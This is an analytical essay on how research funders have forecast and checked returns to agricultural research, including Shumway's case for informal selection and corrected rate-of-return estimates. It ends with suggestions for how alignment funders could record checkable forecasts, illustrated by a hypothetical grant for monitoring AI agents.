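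Later readers can occasionally check an old forecast against the outcome. In 1976 Easter and Norton analyzed a request for extra federal money for corn and soybean research in the Midwest. Using scientists' estimates, they calculated benefits of 118 to 137 times the cost for two corn programs and 40 to 45 times for two soybean programs. With longer delays, lower chances of success and half the yield gain, the ratios fell to 32–37 for corn and 9–12 for soybeans, though the order of the four programs never changed. As a check on the estimates, they calculated that if all the region's university scientists in these fields were equally productive, the research would raise corn yields in 2000 by 16 bushels an acre.

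National corn yields rose by about 50 bushels an acre over those 25 years. This doesn't confirm the forecast or show that it was too low, because seed companies, fertilizer and earlier research all contributed, and nobody can observe what farmers would have harvested without the university scientists. To make a forecast that could be checked, Easter and Norton would have needed to predict something closer to the research itself, such as the area that farmers would plant with varieties from these programs.

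Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes should also allow for the winner's curse, which makes forecasts for funded programs too high on average even when the experts are unbiased. Planners have no outcomes for the programs they rejected, so they could not tell whether they chose correctly even if their forecasts for the funded programs were perfectly accurate.

### Shumway's argument for informal selection

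Richard Shumway, an economist who had worked on the North Carolina scoring exercise, came to doubt that formal selection was worth its cost. He begins *Subjectivity in Ex Ante Research Evaluation* (Shumway 1981) by noting that American agricultural research had earned extraordinarily high returns in a period when many people in many places chose the projects informally. It was not obvious that a central office with a quantitative model would do better.

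Shumway then questions whether a model could supply what informal judgment lacks. Any evaluation of future research is subjective, whatever the technique, because the numbers come from people's opinions. Past results are also a poor guide, because scientists do not discover the same thing twice, whereas a manufacturer who has built a thousand engines can predict the cost of the next one. A more elaborate calculation is therefore of limited help.

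The drawbacks of formal selection may matter most. Shumway thinks it takes up scientists' time, damages their morale and causes their "artistic" research tools, such as imagination and intuition, to waste away. The phrase alludes to an article by the economist George Ladd. A scientist who must justify every project with estimates of probability and benefit may stop proposing projects that began as hunches.

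Other economists shared the concern about time. Easter and Norton cite one who feared that evaluating some projects could take more resources than the projects themselves, and the organizers of the Iowa exercise wanted a simple model that would not exhaust administrators' patience. Scobie, in a guide for research managers that grew out of a later paper by Shumway, warns that priority analysis can itself use a significant amount of the money it is supposed to allocate. In *Behavior and Productivity Implications of Institutional and Project Funding of Research*, Bredahl, Bryant and Ruttan (1979) modeled the time that scientists lose to competing for grants but did not estimate how much they lose.

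ICRISAT's figures give a rough idea of the direct cost of planning. Its 1990s plan included a theme on how to allocate research resources, budgeted at $0.21 million in the first year out of a core budget of $19.7 million. If that were the whole cost, planning would have had to make the remaining research about 1% more valuable to break even. Scientists also had to complete a 14-item protocol for each theme. If planning also took two weeks of every scientist's year, the required improvement would be between 5% and 6%.

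That seems achievable, since the institute's own estimates of net benefit per dollar differed by a factor of about 270 between the best and worst themes. Even fairly poor estimates could help a planner avoid the worst themes. But this calculation omits morale and lost hunches, which Shumway considered at least as important and which nobody has measured. The model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) gives some theoretical support to this worry, because scientists in the model respond to advance review by proposing safer work.

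### Testing the argument against the returns

Economists have repeatedly found that agricultural research earned high returns. *A meta-analysis of the rates of return to agricultural R & D* (Alston et al., 2000) combined the results of nearly 300 studies. The average rate of return was about 80% a year, and the median about 44%.

These rates are easy to misread. The usual measure is the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's benefits are worth as much as its costs. If research costs $1 million today and produces $400,000 a year for 30 years, its internal rate of return is 40%. Farmers and consumers receive the benefits each year and can't reinvest them at 40%. If they earn 5% instead, they have about $27 million after 30 years, the same as $1 million growing at 11.6% a year. A savings account paying 40% would turn $1 million into about $24 billion over the same period.

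In 2014, Terrance Hurley, Xudong Rao and Philip Pardey made this kind of correction to more than 2,000 published estimates. The median fell from 39% to about 10% a year, which is still a good return.

Ranking projects by internal rate of return can also mislead a planner. Another $1 million project that produces a single benefit of $1.4 million after one year has the same 40% rate. But at a 5% discount rate, its net benefit is $0.33 million, compared with $5.1 million for the 30-year project.

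Many studies also assess projects already considered successful. Fuglie says the International Potato Center chose success stories for its ex post studies and used their combined benefits to justify its funding to donors. For its fortieth anniversary, ACIAR (2022) published a large study of returns. ACIAR's *40 years of impact* explains that the projects with quantified benefits made up about 10% of its investment in research partnerships. An earlier ACIAR review warned that the projects chosen for assessment might not be representative.

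Choosing successful projects to study inflates the measured return, but the results can still justify spending on the whole program. Suppose an agency spends $1 million on each of 100 projects and studies the best ten, which produced $30 million each. Those ten returned $30 per dollar. Even if the other 90 achieved nothing, the agency as a whole returned $3 per dollar. ACIAR's earlier review used this reasoning to find that a limited set of studies justified all of its spending on joint projects with partner countries, once it counted future benefits. Those benefits are forecasts, so a study that economists call ex post can still be partly ex ante.

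Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. According to the IAASTD chapter on Weltagrarbericht, many estimates leave out spillovers to other places and often ignore good or bad environmental effects. The returns were probably high, though much lower than the best-known figures.

That is not enough to support Shumway's argument, because high average returns do not show that planners divided the money well. Suppose a country spends $90 million on wheat research and $10 million on cassava research, and each has returned $10 per dollar. If another $1 million would add $2 million in benefits if spent on wheat and $15 million if spent on cassava, moving $1 million from wheat to cassava would gain $13 million. A study of average returns would not detect the problem. Very high returns may even mean that the country turned down many good projects for lack of money.

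The return on an additional dollar in each program is better evidence. Easter and Norton describe a study in which Maury Bredahl and Willis Peterson estimated this return for American research on cash grains, poultry, dairy and other livestock. All four estimates were between about 35% and 50% a year. If they are right, moving money between the four groups could have gained only a little, which supports Shumway's view that informal selection had worked reasonably well. But the estimates cover only four broad groups in one country, and a group's average can hide large mistakes within it.

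Nobody has compared similar research systems that differed only in how formally they set priorities, so we can't say whether formal methods would have raised those returns. According to Bredahl and colleagues' figures for 1977, the American state experiment stations got 61% of their money from state sources and 30% from federal ones, so many legislatures and station directors were making separate choices. In alignment, by contrast, one foundation supplies more than half of the money. If its staff choose grants informally, those decisions are still concentrated in one organization, and Shumway's evidence is of little use for predicting how well their method will work.

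### Programs and projects

Defenders of formal methods accept part of Shumway's criticism. Alston and Pardey (1995), in *Research Evaluation Requirements in the CGIAR*, recommend economic assessment mainly for broad programs, as the 1995 textbook does. They think peer review may work best for choosing projects within a program, such as one on rice breeding. A central office can make decisions by formal assessment only if it can get the relevant information at a reasonable cost, which is much more likely for ten programs than for 500 projects.

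This answers the objection about scientists' time quite well. It also leaves room for hunches, since a planner who sets the total for rice breeding doesn't need to approve each cross between varieties. It answers the objection about subjectivity less well, because estimates for whole programs are still opinions.

The reply also depends on the programs being of similar kinds. Alston and Pardey note that the benefits of basic research are harder to assess than those of applied research. IAASTD considers methods based on expected costs and benefits very useful for choosing among applied programs but of very little use for choosing between basic and applied research. Rice and wheat breeding differ little in how basic or applied they are, but alignment theory and dangerous-capability evaluations differ greatly, so even supporters of these methods expect them to help little with the choice that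 matters most to an alignment funder.

A funder could set a budget for theory through discussion and use formal estimates to divide the rest among more applied agendas. Monitoring and scalable oversight, for instance, both produce methods that developers could use on their models, so their costs, delays and likely adoption are easier to compare.

### What alignment funders could record now

Agricultural planners lost much of what they could have learned because they did not keep forecasts in a form that others could check, or did not publish the results. An alignment funder can avoid this loss at little expense if it starts recording its forecasts before it knows the outcomes. The protocols in which ICRISAT's scientists wrote down their estimates for each research theme are a useful model. The table adapts them to a hypothetical $20 million grant for monitoring AI agents.

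| Item | Example of a forecast | When somebody could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A method that catches 90% of harmful actions in a named test, with few false alarms | End of 2029 |
| Chance of success | 60% | After many similar forecasts |
| Cost and staff | $20 million and 25 researchers | Every year |
| Adoption | Three of five named developers use the method | End of 2031 |
| Without the grant | Another group produces the same result 18 months later | Partly, from competing work |
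| Benefit | Prevents 10% of the expected harm if every developer uses it | No known way |

The funder should keep each expert's estimates separately, with the reasons and the date, because nobody could tell from an average whose judgment was good. Someone who gains nothing from a favorable result should decide whether the method passed the test.

To learn whether the exercise changed its budget, the funder also needs to know how it would have divided the money without it. Each decision-maker could write down their preferred division before anyone sees the scores. If the final budget matches these notes, the scores had little influence, though they may still have reassured the decision-makers. The funder could log the hours that staff and researchers spend, to measure how much work the exercise takes.

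Learning whether the ranking improved results takes a little more money. Some rejected proposals will find other funders, and the first funder can follow their progress almost for free. It could also reserve perhaps 5% of its budget for proposals that ranked low but seemed safe, and choose among them at random. If the chosen proposals reach their milestones as often as top-ranked ones of similar difficulty, the ranking is not predicting success.

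Alston and Pardey find it hard to justify ex post evaluation that nobody intends to use for a decision, so the funder might schedule each check shortly before it decides on renewals. They also distinguish evaluations meant to justify funding from those meant to improve its allocation. A funder that wants to improve allocation needs to study a sample that includes its failures, not just the successes that a center would naturally study to impress donors.

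These records would test nearly everything in the table except the benefit, because there is not yet a way to measure the benefit of alignment research after the fact. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Public Research Yields High Returns... Measured in More Than Dollars* describes a milder form of this problem in agriculture. After Congress passed the Clean Water Act, government scientists adapted their models of soil movement to study water quality, and the users of that work were largely regulators. Its value depended on what the regulators did with it, and dangerous-capability evaluations are hard to value for the same reason.

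The most important harm for alignment research as a whole has also not happened. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year and research reduces it to 4%, which would be a great achievement. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 60% to 66%. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the research had worked should raise it to only about 53% after ten years without a catastrophe.

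Smaller incidents are more frequent and would provide more data. But a company that installs better monitoring will discover incidents it used to miss, so the number it reports could rise because the research succeeded.
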